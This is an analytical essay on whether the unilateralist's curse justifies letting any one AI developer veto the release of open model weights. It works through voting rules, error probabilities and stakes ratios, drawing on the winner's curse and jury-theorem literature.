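# The unilateralist's curse as a case for asymmetric vetoes over AI model release

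## The argument from the unilateralist's curse to a veto

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any member can act alone on their own estimate of the action's value, even if every member means well. Publishing a powerful AI model seems to be such an action. Suppose five developers have each trained a model of about the same ability, and each could put theirs on the internet for anyone to download. All five want what is best for the world. Four study their models and conclude that publication is too dangerous. The fifth has much the same evidence but judges that the benefits outweigh the danger, and publishes. Anyone can then download a model of that ability, so it makes little difference that the other four developers withheld theirs.

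Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas described the pattern in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal version, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), has no AI example, but one of its imagined cases resembles publishing a model because both release information that can be copied and spread. In that case, a group of scientists accidentally makes an HIV variant that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference.

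The question is whether such a group should commit to a much stricter rule that lets any one of the five stop the others from publishing. Bostrom and colleagues did not propose that rule, and arguing for it from their result takes several further steps.

No such veto binds developers in general today. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer decides whether to publish using its own judgment, with no shared standard. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its downloadable model gpt-oss for more safety testing, which included deliberately training it to perform malicious tasks. The company decided that the model was no more dangerous than those already available, and released it. Within weeks the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. This example shows developers making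 the same kind of decision separately and with different amounts of checking, although it differs from the five-developer case because nobody refused to release.

### Open weights, hosted access and scaling

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

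Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. According to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), this lets the developer update the safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a user, or shut the whole system down. One such withdrawal happened in mid-2026, when Anthropic's hosted models went offline. They returned after a two-week standoff with the US government, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

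Open weights are parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. None of the controls on Zhang's list still works after publication. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that nobody can roll back all the existing copies or make sure that they all receive safety updates, and much of the argument rests on this fact. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of such "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

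A developer can also choose an intermediate arrangement, such as giving the weights only to vetted users. Zhang draws the important line at public download, which seems right for present purposes because the developer cannot reverse the release after that point.

Proposals for a veto over release often also cover scaling, which means training a substantially more capable model, usually with more computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI far more capable than people, argues for stopping before training because no reliable method predicts when a system will acquire dangerous abilities. It adds that better algorithms also raise capability, so limiting only algorithms or only computing power leaves the other route open. The argument below fits scaling less well than release, because a developer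 can delete a model it regrets training. It is strongest for published weights.

### Rules a group can use

A group deciding on a release can use a k-of-n rule, under which the release goes ahead if at least k of the n members approve. The threshold k can be any number from one to n. The main versions for five developers are as follows.

| Rule | Approvals needed | Refusals that block | One in favour, four against | Four in favour, one against |
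|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 1 | 5 | Release | Release |
| Majority | 3 | 3 | Block | Release |
| Supermajority (here, four of five) | 4 | 2 | Block | Release |
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 | Block | Block |

The any-one rule needs no vote and no committee. It is what a group has when it has agreed on nothing.

The fourth column matters for the argument. In the opening case, one developer was in favour and four were against, so every rule except the any-one rule would have stopped the release. The case is therefore a good reason to have some collective rule, but not a reason to prefer unanimity to a simple majority. Those two rules give different results when most members want to go ahead and a few do not. At the extreme, four are in favour and one refuses, and anyone who wants a veto has to defend blocking the release in that case.

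Rules can also give some members more power than others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project to build AI able to do essentially all economically useful work. Publishing model weights would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries. This supermajority rule would give the United States a veto, because it would hold 52% of the votes. No other founder could block a release by itself.

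An asymmetric veto is a rule under which every member must agree to a release or a scale-up, so any one member can block it and none can force it through. The asymmetry is between blocking and going ahead. All members have the same power, unlike in the United Nations Security Council, where only the five permanent members can veto. The any-one rule has the opposite asymmetry because one member can force a release and no member can prevent it.

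The effect of a veto depends on which proposals members can block. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study AI chips with a built-in processor that would enforce internationally agreed rules. In their basic design, a set of major states, the "approvers", must all sign any change to those rules. The approver most tolerant of risk can therefore block a new restriction, and Aarne and Petrie say that this approver's risk tolerance then dominates the system. Requiring consensus preserves the default when members disagree, so an asymmetric veto can hold back a release only if the default is not to release.

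### The argument in steps

1. Several actors can each take the step alone. Each can publish weights, or train a much stronger model, without the others' permission.
2. They share an aim, the common good, but each can err in judging whether the step serves it.
3. One act is enough. After one actor has published, the restraint of the others no longer keeps the capability out of circulation.
4. Nobody can undo the act.
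5. A wrongful release is far worse than a wrongful block. A wrongful release puts out a model that does more harm than good; a wrongful block stops a model that would have done more good than harm.
6. Therefore all the actors should have to agree before the step, and any one of them should be able to block it.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others do. They assume that everyone cares only about the common good and misjudges it at random, in either direction, so the curse doesn't require anyone to be greedy or reckless. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one of them overestimates the value of acting, and under the any-one rule that person decides for the group.

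All three premises have some support in the case of AI, though it is unclear how well real developers fit them. The gpt-oss episode is an example of developers deciding separately. On the chance of error, Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If so, a developer who finds nothing alarming has learned less than it might think. Informed people also reach different estimates. In July 2026 dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government to leave open weights unrestricted, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Commercial interest surely explains part of that split,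 but part of it is a disagreement about facts, since Amodei rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the practical side of the third premise. If a single developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can turn to that model and avoid other developers' precautions.

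These three premises imply that the any-one rule produces too many releases, but not that the group needs unanimity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest gentler remedies. Members can pool their information, discount their own estimates because each decides the matter only if it is the highest, or defer to the group, for instance by majority vote. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so it is robust to outliers, and in their five-member calculations it came close to the best possible result. They also treat one member's power to spoil an initiative as the same problem in reverse, and use the Security Council as an example. A veto would let the most pessimistic member decide instead of the most optimistic, so if the curse is the only consideration, a majority vote looks better than either.

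Premises 4 and 5 have to break that tie, and neither follows from the curse. Bostrom and colleagues say explicitly that irreversibility makes the problem worse but that the problem exists without it, since reversing a mistake wastes resources and harm may occur before anyone notices. The evidence that nobody can undo a release is about open weights. Irreversibility matters to the choice of rule because a group can vote again next year on a model it has blocked but cannot take back one it has published.

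The assumption of unequal stakes is the most contestable part of the argument. In the 2016 article's worked example, large gains are exactly as likely as large losses, which gives no reason to favour blocking. The case for unequal stakes comes from work on catastrophic misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that malicious actors could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that open-weight models add to the danger. Amodei's July 2026 statement for Anthropic gives a more specific reason to expect unequal stakes in biology: a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building a defence takes years even if all goes well.

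The same statement calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asks for mandatory safety testing of the most capable models, open and closed, without a ban on open weights as a category. So even a developer worried about misuse does not accept premise 5 for every model. Others doubt it even for the most capable ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the risks speculative and warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls could lead to "digital feudalism". If that is right, a wrongful block also does serious harm. The premise is plausible for models that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. It is false for a model whose worst realistic misuse is somewhat better spam, so the argument for a veto over that model's release fails.

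Even if all five premises are accepted, the argument has two gaps. First, "far worse" has to mean bad enough to outweigh the loss of all the good releases that a single mistaken refusal would stop, and whether it is that bad has to be calculated. Second, the conclusion doesn't specify who "all" are. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem about their own majority vote. A vote among those able to act excludes anyone who decided early on that the project was a bad idea and never developed the ability, which biases the vote towards optimists. They also note that deferring to national law only moves the problem to the level of nations, where the one most in favour of the step is the most likely to allow it. For example, even if five American developers could each veto the others' releases, they could not veto a release by a sixth developer in China.

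### Who has argued for this

Nobody appears to have published a full argument from the curse to a veto over AI release. The 2013 working paper goes a little way toward one by urging people to promote institutions that make unilateralist situations less likely, especially in matters of global significance, but it does not say that those institutions should require unanimity.

Aarne and Petrie come closest to the conclusion that a veto is desirable. In their scheme, each set of rules expires after a few months and a chip whose rules have expired locks down, so a single approver could in principle halt the industry by refusing to sign. They mostly treat this as a fault to repair, for example by letting a majority of approvers extend the old rules. But in a short passage headed "Embracing Veto Power", they consider the view that this power is desirable because AI development could then go ahead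 only with the consent of all major stakeholders. The reason they give is that the consequences are global and might be existential for humanity. This argument is based on stakes and consent and does not use the statistics of error.

Two other papers share either the argument's conclusion or its starting problem. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want research institutions to have a formal veto over military uses of AI work. They argue that responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody can stop a harmful use, and that institutions which hold back lose out to those which do not. Their argument does not involve honest misjudgment. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that rivals racing to build highly general AI will deploy it too early. They go ahead even when the expected result is bad because waiting would let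 a rival win and would not spare them the catastrophe, not because they misjudge the AI's value. Tan's remedies are legal liability and sharing the winner's gains.

The numbered argument therefore combines parts that different people published for different purposes. The curse comes from Bostrom and colleagues, the claim that a released model cannot be recalled comes from the literature on open weights, and the claim that the stakes are unequal comes from writing on national security and misuse. The closest published version of the universal consent requirement comes from Aarne and Petrie.

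## Why the most optimistic actor decides

Suppose releasing an AI model has one true value for the world, which Bostrom and colleagues call V*. It is positive if the release would do more good than harm, and negative if the reverse. None of the N actors able to release the model knows V*. Each has an estimate, equal to V* plus an error, and releases the model if that estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors average zero and are independent, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's.

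Take a release that would do harm, so that V* is below zero. An actor wrongly favours it if their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. Let F(d) be the probability that an error is no larger than d. One actor then avoids the mistake with probability F(−V*), and all N avoid it with that probability multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them wrongly favours the release is what remains:

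P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In the paper's main example, V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor wrongly releases 15.9% of the time. The chance of a wrongful release is 29.2% with two actors, 49.9% with four, and 57.8% with five. (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four actors, which is slightly too high.) Under the any-one rule, a group of five is therefore wrong more often than right, even though each member is right 84% of the time.

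The any-one rule almost never prevents a beneficial release. If V* is +1, the model goes unreleased only if all five actors underestimate V* badly enough to refuse, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

The chance of a wrongful release depends on how large the harm is compared with the typical error. With five actors and the same errors, a release worth −2 goes ahead 10.9% of the time and a release worth −0.5 goes ahead 84.2% of the time. An obvious disaster is therefore fairly unlikely to be released, because hardly anyone misjudges it. But errors may also be larger when the stakes are higher. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, a published reply that accepts the argument, points out that people have little data on rare disasters and rely on theoretical models, so their conclusions differ widely. If the errors in the main example were twice as large, the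 chance of a wrongful release would rise from 57.8% to 84.2%.

Bostrom and colleagues prove in the working paper that the chance of a wrongful release approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless there is a limit to how much an actor can overestimate the value of release and the harm exceeds that limit.

Selfish motives or a general tendency to optimism would cause more wrongful releases, but the curse would exist without them. Even a general tendency to pessimism would only raise the number of actors at which a wrongful release becomes likely. If every actor's estimate were on average one unit too low, a release worth −1 would still be more likely than not to go ahead once there were 31 actors.

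### The winner's curse

Economists had studied a similar problem for decades. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned so little for the companies that bought them. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) sets out their reasoning. A tract holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, but each company's geologists estimate that amount differently, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Even if the estimates are correct on average, the winner's is probably too high, so winners tend to earn less than they expected.

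The most optimistic bidder can bid far more than the second most optimistic. In a 1969 sale of drilling rights in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

Thaler also describes an experiment showing that the winner's curse can occur even when most bidders are too pessimistic. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had business students bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of about $2 for the winner. Most students' low estimates did not prevent this loss because the highest bidder won each auction.

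The two curses differ in who gains and who loses. A bidder wants a bargain and loses its own money if it bids too much, whereas an actor in Bostrom and colleagues' model wants what is best for everyone, and its mistakes harm everyone. An oil company can also see its losses in its own accounts, which gives it a reason to correct its bidding. An actor whose mistakes fall mostly on other people may not have that reason.

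### The same people under a majority vote

Large groups can also be very good at getting things right. The best-known result of this kind is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of each other, then the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

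The actors in the main example meet these conditions, since each is right 84.1% of the time and their errors are independent. The theorem and the curse therefore apply to the same actors with the same evidence, and only the decision rule differs. The table gives the results for a release worth −1.

| Number of actors | Wrongful release, any-one rule | Wrongful release, majority vote | Average error of the highest estimate |
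|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
| 3 | 40.4% | 6.8% | +0.85 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 3.1% | +1.16 |
| 11 | 85.0% | 0.4% | +1.59 |

The last column explains the difference. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Its highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates by a lot. With five actors, the highest estimate is 1.16 too high on average, which is enough to make a release worth −1 look beneficial. A majority vote in effect uses the middle estimate, while the any-one rule uses the highest.

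### When actors make the same mistake

So far we have assumed that errors are independent, which is unrealistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that people judge independently just because they don't influence one another. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but if they have read the same reports and learned the same methods, whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. If five developers rely on the same safety test and it misses a danger, all five will probably miss it.

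Shared errors weaken the curse. Suppose that all five actors make exactly the same error half the time and err independently, as before, the rest of the time. The chance of a wrongful release is 15.9% when they share an error, because they then behave like one actor, and 57.8% when they don't. The average is about 37%, roughly what two or three independent actors would produce. If each actor's error is instead partly common to all five and partly their own, in equal measure (a correlation of 0.5), the chance is about 41%.

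Shared errors also take away much of the benefit of deciding together. In the half-and-half case, the chance that a majority approves the harmful release rises from 3.1% to 9.5%. The any-one rule loses its main virtue too, because the chance that five actors all turn down a release worth +1 rises from one in 10,000 to about 8%. Bostrom and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Krishna Ladha showing that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but there is a limit.

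At the extreme, where all five always make the same error, every rule gives the same 15.9%. No voting rule, including one that lets any member block, protects a group from a mistake that all its members make. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches only the chance that the jurors' shared evidence is not misleading. So a group deciding on a release may gain more from a second, different test than from a sixth member who has studied the first one.

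### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues mainly recommend a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, anyone who is acting for the common good, and who could take or spoil a step alone, should become less likely to do so. The reduction should be large enough that, if everyone in their position did the same, the group would on average no longer act too often or too seldom. Bostrom and colleagues give three versions, which differ in what the actors have to do.

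One remedy is for the five actors to share their estimates and act on the average, which cuts the chance of a wrongful release in the main example from 57.8% to 1.3%. Auctions offer a partial parallel. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the winner's curse is a smaller problem when the price rises in the open, because bidders can see when their rivals drop out and learn from it.

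Actors often can't share all their information, though, because they may not know who the others are, or the information itself may be dangerous. People also keep disagreeing after they have heard all the same facts. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and know one another's conclusions, but real people rarely start from the same beliefs.

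In another version, actors don't communicate, but each applies a stricter standard. An actor's choice changes the outcome only if nobody else releases the model, in which case economists call the actor pivotal. Each actor should therefore judge the release as if everyone else had decided against it, which means setting a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues work out the best threshold for a case in which V* follows a standard normal distribution, so that actors initially think a release is as likely to be good as bad. The best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead from 49.9% to 8.8%. But the group then misses a release worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens with a threshold of zero.

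*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, builds on this reasoning to argue that the curse affects only actors who naively follow their own judgment. It uses a simpler set-up in which each actor thinks a paper is either good or bad to publish, and is right with a fixed probability. Suppose there are five actors who are each right 75% of the time. If one favours publishing and learns that the other four are against, the chance that publishing is good is only one in 28, so a rational actor would stay silent. But if everybody reasoned this way, nobody would ever publish, so the others' silence would carry no information and the actor might as well publish after all. The post's solution is for each actor who favours publishing to do so only some of the time. With 15 actors who are each right 75% of the time, they should publish in about 15% of the cases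 where they favour it.

With this, the group is no longer almost certain to publish something harmful, but the actors still do badly, even by the post's own account. Under its formulas, the 15 actors, reasoning ideally but unable to communicate, publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time and fail to publish a good one about 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

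Real people also seem to reason less well than this. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen et al., 2024) reports eight experiments on people who share a goal but have different information, where any one of them can impose a risky event on the rest. In one experiment, which Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates on a computer, a prize is in one of two boxes, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private clue with a stated chance of being right. By Baldava's fit to the data, players in groups of three insisted on box B when they were about 76% sure the prize was there, close to the best threshold of 75%. In groups of fifty, the best threshold rises to about 97%, but the players' own would rise only to about 77%.

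Auction experiments support this. Thaler reports that John Kagel and Dan Levin found that bidders bid more aggressively in larger groups, when they should have bid more cautiously. Groups of three to five bidders typically made a profit, but groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction on average, when the best strategy would have earned them $4.68. In another of Kagel's studies, managers from construction firms, who bid against competitors for a living, did no better than students.

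The evidence from real markets is more mixed. *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (Thaler and Imas, 2025) concludes that experts fall for the winner's curse even when the stakes are high, such as American football teams that trade up to get the first pick of new players and usually regret it. But the LessWrong post cites a 2003 study of US government auctions which found that firms bid very rationally. Practice may explain some of this, since oil companies bid on hundreds of tracts. Someone deciding whether to publish a new and possibly dangerous technology may get no practice, so relying on a stricter personal standard alone seems unwise.

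In the remaining version, actors keep their own opinions but let someone else's decision, or the group's, settle what they do. Bostrom and colleagues begin with a deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person able to act decides and everyone else abstains. This lifts the curse by removing the group's bias towards acting, but it wastes what everyone else knows, so the group is only as accurate as one person. They also suggest three serious norms. Actors can defer to existing laws and customs where these would prevent the curse. They can hold a majority vote and abide by the result. If a vote is impossible, each can go ahead only if they believe a majority would approve. This last norm helps even though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, as long as the most enthusiastic realise they are unusually enthusiastic.

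Armstrong thinks existing institutions already do much to counter the curse. A chemist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on. Someone else can stop it at many later stages of drug development, so one person's optimism does little damage. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where society has no such protection, and names future AI as a case that combines a new technology, weak regulation and a small chance of disaster.

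### How the remedies compare

Bostrom and colleagues compare the remedies for five actors by plotting each remedy's average payoff over a range of values of V*. The table uses the same assumptions and gives the chance of error at two of those values. When the remedy is a stricter personal standard, the best threshold is about 1.13.

| What the five actors do | Harmful release goes ahead (V* = −1) | Good release does not happen (V* = +1) |
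|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Each acts only above a stricter threshold | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All pool their estimates and use the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Majority voting does nearly as well as pooling and is much easier, because each member only has to vote yes or no, without calculating a threshold or knowing what the others believe. But the actors must be able to find one another and be willing to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group of five nations in which one wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome, and suggest that the other four might fairly exclude it.

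"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers majority voting as one norm that a group might combine with others. It acknowledges that majority voting has well-known problems, that another voting procedure might be better, and that people who defied the majority may have done more good than harm in the past. But it does not recommend unanimity, which suffers from the curse in reverse. Its model, however, counts a unit of harm the same as a unit of lost benefit. In the table, a majority vote makes the two kinds of mistake equally often, which is good only for a group that minds them equally.

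## How unequal the stakes must be before one refusal should block

Requiring every member to approve a release removes the unilateralist's curse but creates the reverse problem, because the lowest estimate of its value now decides instead of the highest. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

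Adding members makes this error more likely, just as it makes wrongful releases more likely under the any-one rule. If any one of eleven members can block, they wrongly stop a release worth +1 in 85.0% of cases. This is a problem for anyone who cites the curse to support a review board on which any single reader can stop a publication, because one reader who misjudges a harmless text can block it alone, just as one author who misjudges a dangerous text can publish it alone.

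### The two errors under each rule

The table shows both errors for five members who vote independently and are each right 84.1% of the time. The model they are voting on is worth either −1 or +1.

| Rule | Approvals needed | Wrongful release (model worth −1) | Wrongful block (model worth +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Two of five | 2 | 18.1% | 0.28% |
| Majority | 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
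| Four of five | 4 | 0.28% | 18.1% |
| Unanimity | 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Each additional approval required prevents some wrongful releases but causes more wrongful blocks, and the tradeoff gets worse as the threshold rises. Moving from a majority to four of five prevents about 2.8 wrongful releases per hundred harmful models and causes 15 more wrongful blocks per hundred good ones. Moving from four of five to unanimity prevents only another 0.27 wrongful releases per hundred harmful models and causes almost 40 more wrongful blocks per hundred good ones.

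If a group considers the two errors equally bad and thinks good and harmful models are equally common, it should choose majority rule, which has the smallest total error. A case for the veto therefore has to rest on unequal stakes or on something about the votes that the table leaves out.

### Two reviewers who disagree

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of screening projects. In a polyarchy, two firms review projects separately, and a project goes ahead if either firm accepts it. In a hierarchy, a project must pass a lower bureau and then a higher one. These are the any-one rule and unanimity for a group of two. If the reviewers are equally strict in both systems, the polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones.

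The polyarchy and the hierarchy give the same result when both reviewers agree, so the choice between them depends only on the projects with mixed reviews. The polyarchy is better if those projects make money on average, and the hierarchy is better if they lose money.

Suppose that the two reviewers are equally skilled and each is as likely to approve a bad project as to refuse a good one. One approval and one refusal then cancel out, and the group knows no more than it did before the reviews. If good and bad projects are equally common, the group should require agreement whenever a wrongful approval is worse than a wrongful refusal. A slight inequality of stakes is therefore enough to justify a mutual veto between two developers. With five developers, a lone refusal has four approvals against it, so the stakes must be more unequal to justify a veto.

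### The calculation for five members

Let the stakes ratio, R, be the loss from releasing a harmful model divided by the gain missed by blocking a good one. If R is 10, releasing a harmful model does ten times as much harm as releasing a good one does good. Releasing a model is worthwhile on average when the odds that it is good are greater than R to 1.

Start from even odds. A member who is right with probability p approves a good model with probability p and a harmful one with probability 1 − p. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that the model is good by p/(1 − p), which is 5.3 when p is 84.1%, and a refusal divides the odds by the same number. After all the votes are in, the group should release the model if

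(p/(1 − p))^(approvals − refusals) > R

With three approvals and two refusals, the odds that the model is good are 5.3 to 1. With four approvals and one refusal, they are 5.3 cubed, or about 149 to 1, and with five approvals they are about 4,190 to 1.

| Stakes ratio R | Best rule for five members |
|---|---|
| 0.19 to 5.3 | Majority |
| 5.3 to 149 | Four of five |
| 149 to 4,190 | Unanimity |
| Above 4,190 | No release, even if all five approve |

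The last two rows of the earlier table also trade 40 additional wrongful blocks for 0.27 fewer wrongful releases, a ratio of about 149 to 1. Someone who wants one refusal to stop a release that four members favour is assuming that one harmful release does more damage than 149 good ones do good. *Information is important to Condorcet jurors* (Ben-Yashar, 2006) gives the general condition for a group of n equally skilled members. With even odds at the start, unanimity is best when R lies between (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2) and (p/(1 − p))^n.

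The calculation assumes that members vote according to their own judgement. Ben-Yashar proves that a member has no reason to do otherwise if the others vote this way too and the group uses the best rule for its stakes. The calculation also assumes that members' accuracy stays the same as R grows. This probably holds for some dangers. For example, whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen is a hard technical question, and it gets no easier if the pathogen would kill a million people instead of a thousand. The assumption is weaker where a larger harm might be easier to notice.

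### Why larger and better groups need the veto less

The formula depends on the margin, the number of approvals minus the number of refusals. At an R of 100, a group with an odd number of these members needs a margin of three, whatever its size. That means four approvals out of five, six out of nine, or twelve out of twenty-one. Under a unanimity rule, the margin must equal the size of the group, so the evidence required increases as members join.

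| Members | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 75% | Each right 84.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 2.3 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 28 |
| 3 | 1.5 to 3.4 | 3 to 27 | 5.3 to 149 |
| 5 | 3.4 to 7.6 | 27 to 243 | 149 to 4,190 |
| 9 | 17 to 38 | 2,187 to 19,683 | 118,000 to 3.3 million |

The entries are the values of R for which unanimity is the best rule. They depend as much on members' accuracy as on the size of the group. If five members are each right only 60% of the time, four approvals are weak evidence and a single refusal leaves real doubt, so the group should use a veto once R passes 3.4. When members are good judges, four of them are very unlikely to all be wrong, so the lone refusal is much more likely to be the mistake.

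Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, reached the same conclusions for committees in general. The number of approvals a committee should require grows more slowly than the committee. If members are equally prone to the two errors, the best rule moves towards a simple majority as the committee gets larger or its members get better at judging.

The stakes can have to be extremely unequal before unanimity is the best rule. *The Unanimity Rule and Extremely Asymmetric Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Danziger, 2016) includes US federal juries, which must be unanimous to convict, among its examples of unanimity rules. For twelve independent jurors who are each right 84.1% of the time, that would be the best rule only if convicting an innocent person were about 18 million times worse than acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone put the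 ratio at ten, for which seven votes out of twelve would be enough. The law may be far too cautious, but surely a large part of the discrepancy arises because jurors don't fit the assumptions. They hear the same witnesses and then argue the case together, so their votes are far from independent.

### Shared errors lower the bar

These figures depend heavily on the members' errors being independent. In the earlier case where the five members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, each member is still right 84.1% of the time. But four approvals may now reflect one shared mistake, so they are much weaker evidence that the model is good. Four approvals against one refusal put the odds that it is good at only about 6 to 1, and five approvals put them at about 39 to 1.

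With this correlation, unanimity is the best rule when R is between roughly 6 and 39, instead of between 149 and 4,190. This makes a veto much easier to defend, because many people would accept that releasing a dangerous model is ten or twenty times worse than withholding a good one. It also lowers the value of R above which even unanimous approval doesn't justify release. If R is 100, independent members should release on four approvals out of five, but members with these shared errors shouldn't release even if all five approve.

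The lower range seems more accurate for AI because developers rely on overlapping tests and read the same research. The exact figures depend on how developers' errors are shared, which nobody has measured.

### How the starting odds change the answer

So far, the group has started with even odds that the model is good or harmful. If it starts with other odds, both ends of the range change in proportion to those odds. When nine proposals in ten are good, the odds are 9 to 1, and five independent members should use unanimity only if R is between about 1,340 and 37,700. When one in ten is good, the range is about 17 to 466.

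Sah and Stiglitz combine the starting odds and the stakes in one ratio, the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones if the organisation accepted every project without screening. The higher this ratio, the more approvals a committee should require. A pool of mostly bad projects can therefore call for the same rule as an evenly mixed pool in which failures do great harm.

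For AI, the starting odds depend on which models come to a vote. Developers who test their models for months before proposing to release them have already filtered out some bad ones, which raises the odds and weakens the case for a veto. The odds may be much lower for the first model to pass some threshold of dangerous ability. A group could reasonably apply different rules to the two cases, even with the same members and the same R.

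The chance of harm and its size must stay separate. Someone who thinks a release is probably harmful should lower the starting odds, while someone who thinks harm is unlikely but would be severe should raise R. Making both adjustments for a single worry overstates the case for blocking.

### How much one refusal reveals

The calculation also assumes that members are as likely to reject a good model as to approve a harmful one. If the two error rates differ, a refusal and an approval carry different amounts of information, which can completely change the case for a veto.

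Five members might rarely raise a false alarm but often miss a danger, each refusing a good model only 2% of the time and approving a harmful one 50% of the time. An approval then roughly doubles the odds that the model is good, while a refusal divides them by 25. Four approvals and one refusal leave the odds at about 0.6 to 1, so the model is more likely harmful than good. These members should let one refusal block even if the two errors are equally costly, and unanimity remains the best rule up to an R of about 29.

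This is perhaps the most promising argument for a veto over AI release, and it doesn't need extreme stakes. It fits David Krueger's point that tests can show danger but not safety. If one laboratory gets a model to produce a working attack and four others fail to, the four failures are weak evidence that the model is safe. But the argument depends on refusals being reliable, so it applies to a member who has demonstrated a specific danger. A member who refuses out of general unease, and would have refused many harmless models too, gives the group much weaker evidence.

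In the opposite case, members vote cautiously. Suppose the five members of the main example know that a wrongful release is worse than a wrongful refusal, so each approves only if their estimate is above 1 instead of above zero. Each now approves a harmful model 2.3% of the time and a good one 50% of the time. A refusal is then only weak evidence that a model is harmful, because members also refuse half of all good models.

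| How the five decide | Wrongful release | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes, unanimity | 0.010% | 57.8% |
| Cautious votes, majority | 0.011% | 50.0% |
| Cautious votes, unanimity | Under 0.000001% | 96.9% |

A majority vote among cautious members protects almost as well as unanimity among ordinary members, and it wrongly blocks somewhat fewer good models. Giving each cautious member a veto as well would count the same caution twice, and the group would release about one good model in 32. At an R of 1,000, the best rule is unanimity for ordinary members and a majority for these cautious ones. Unanimity becomes the best rule for the cautious members only when R passes about 119,000.

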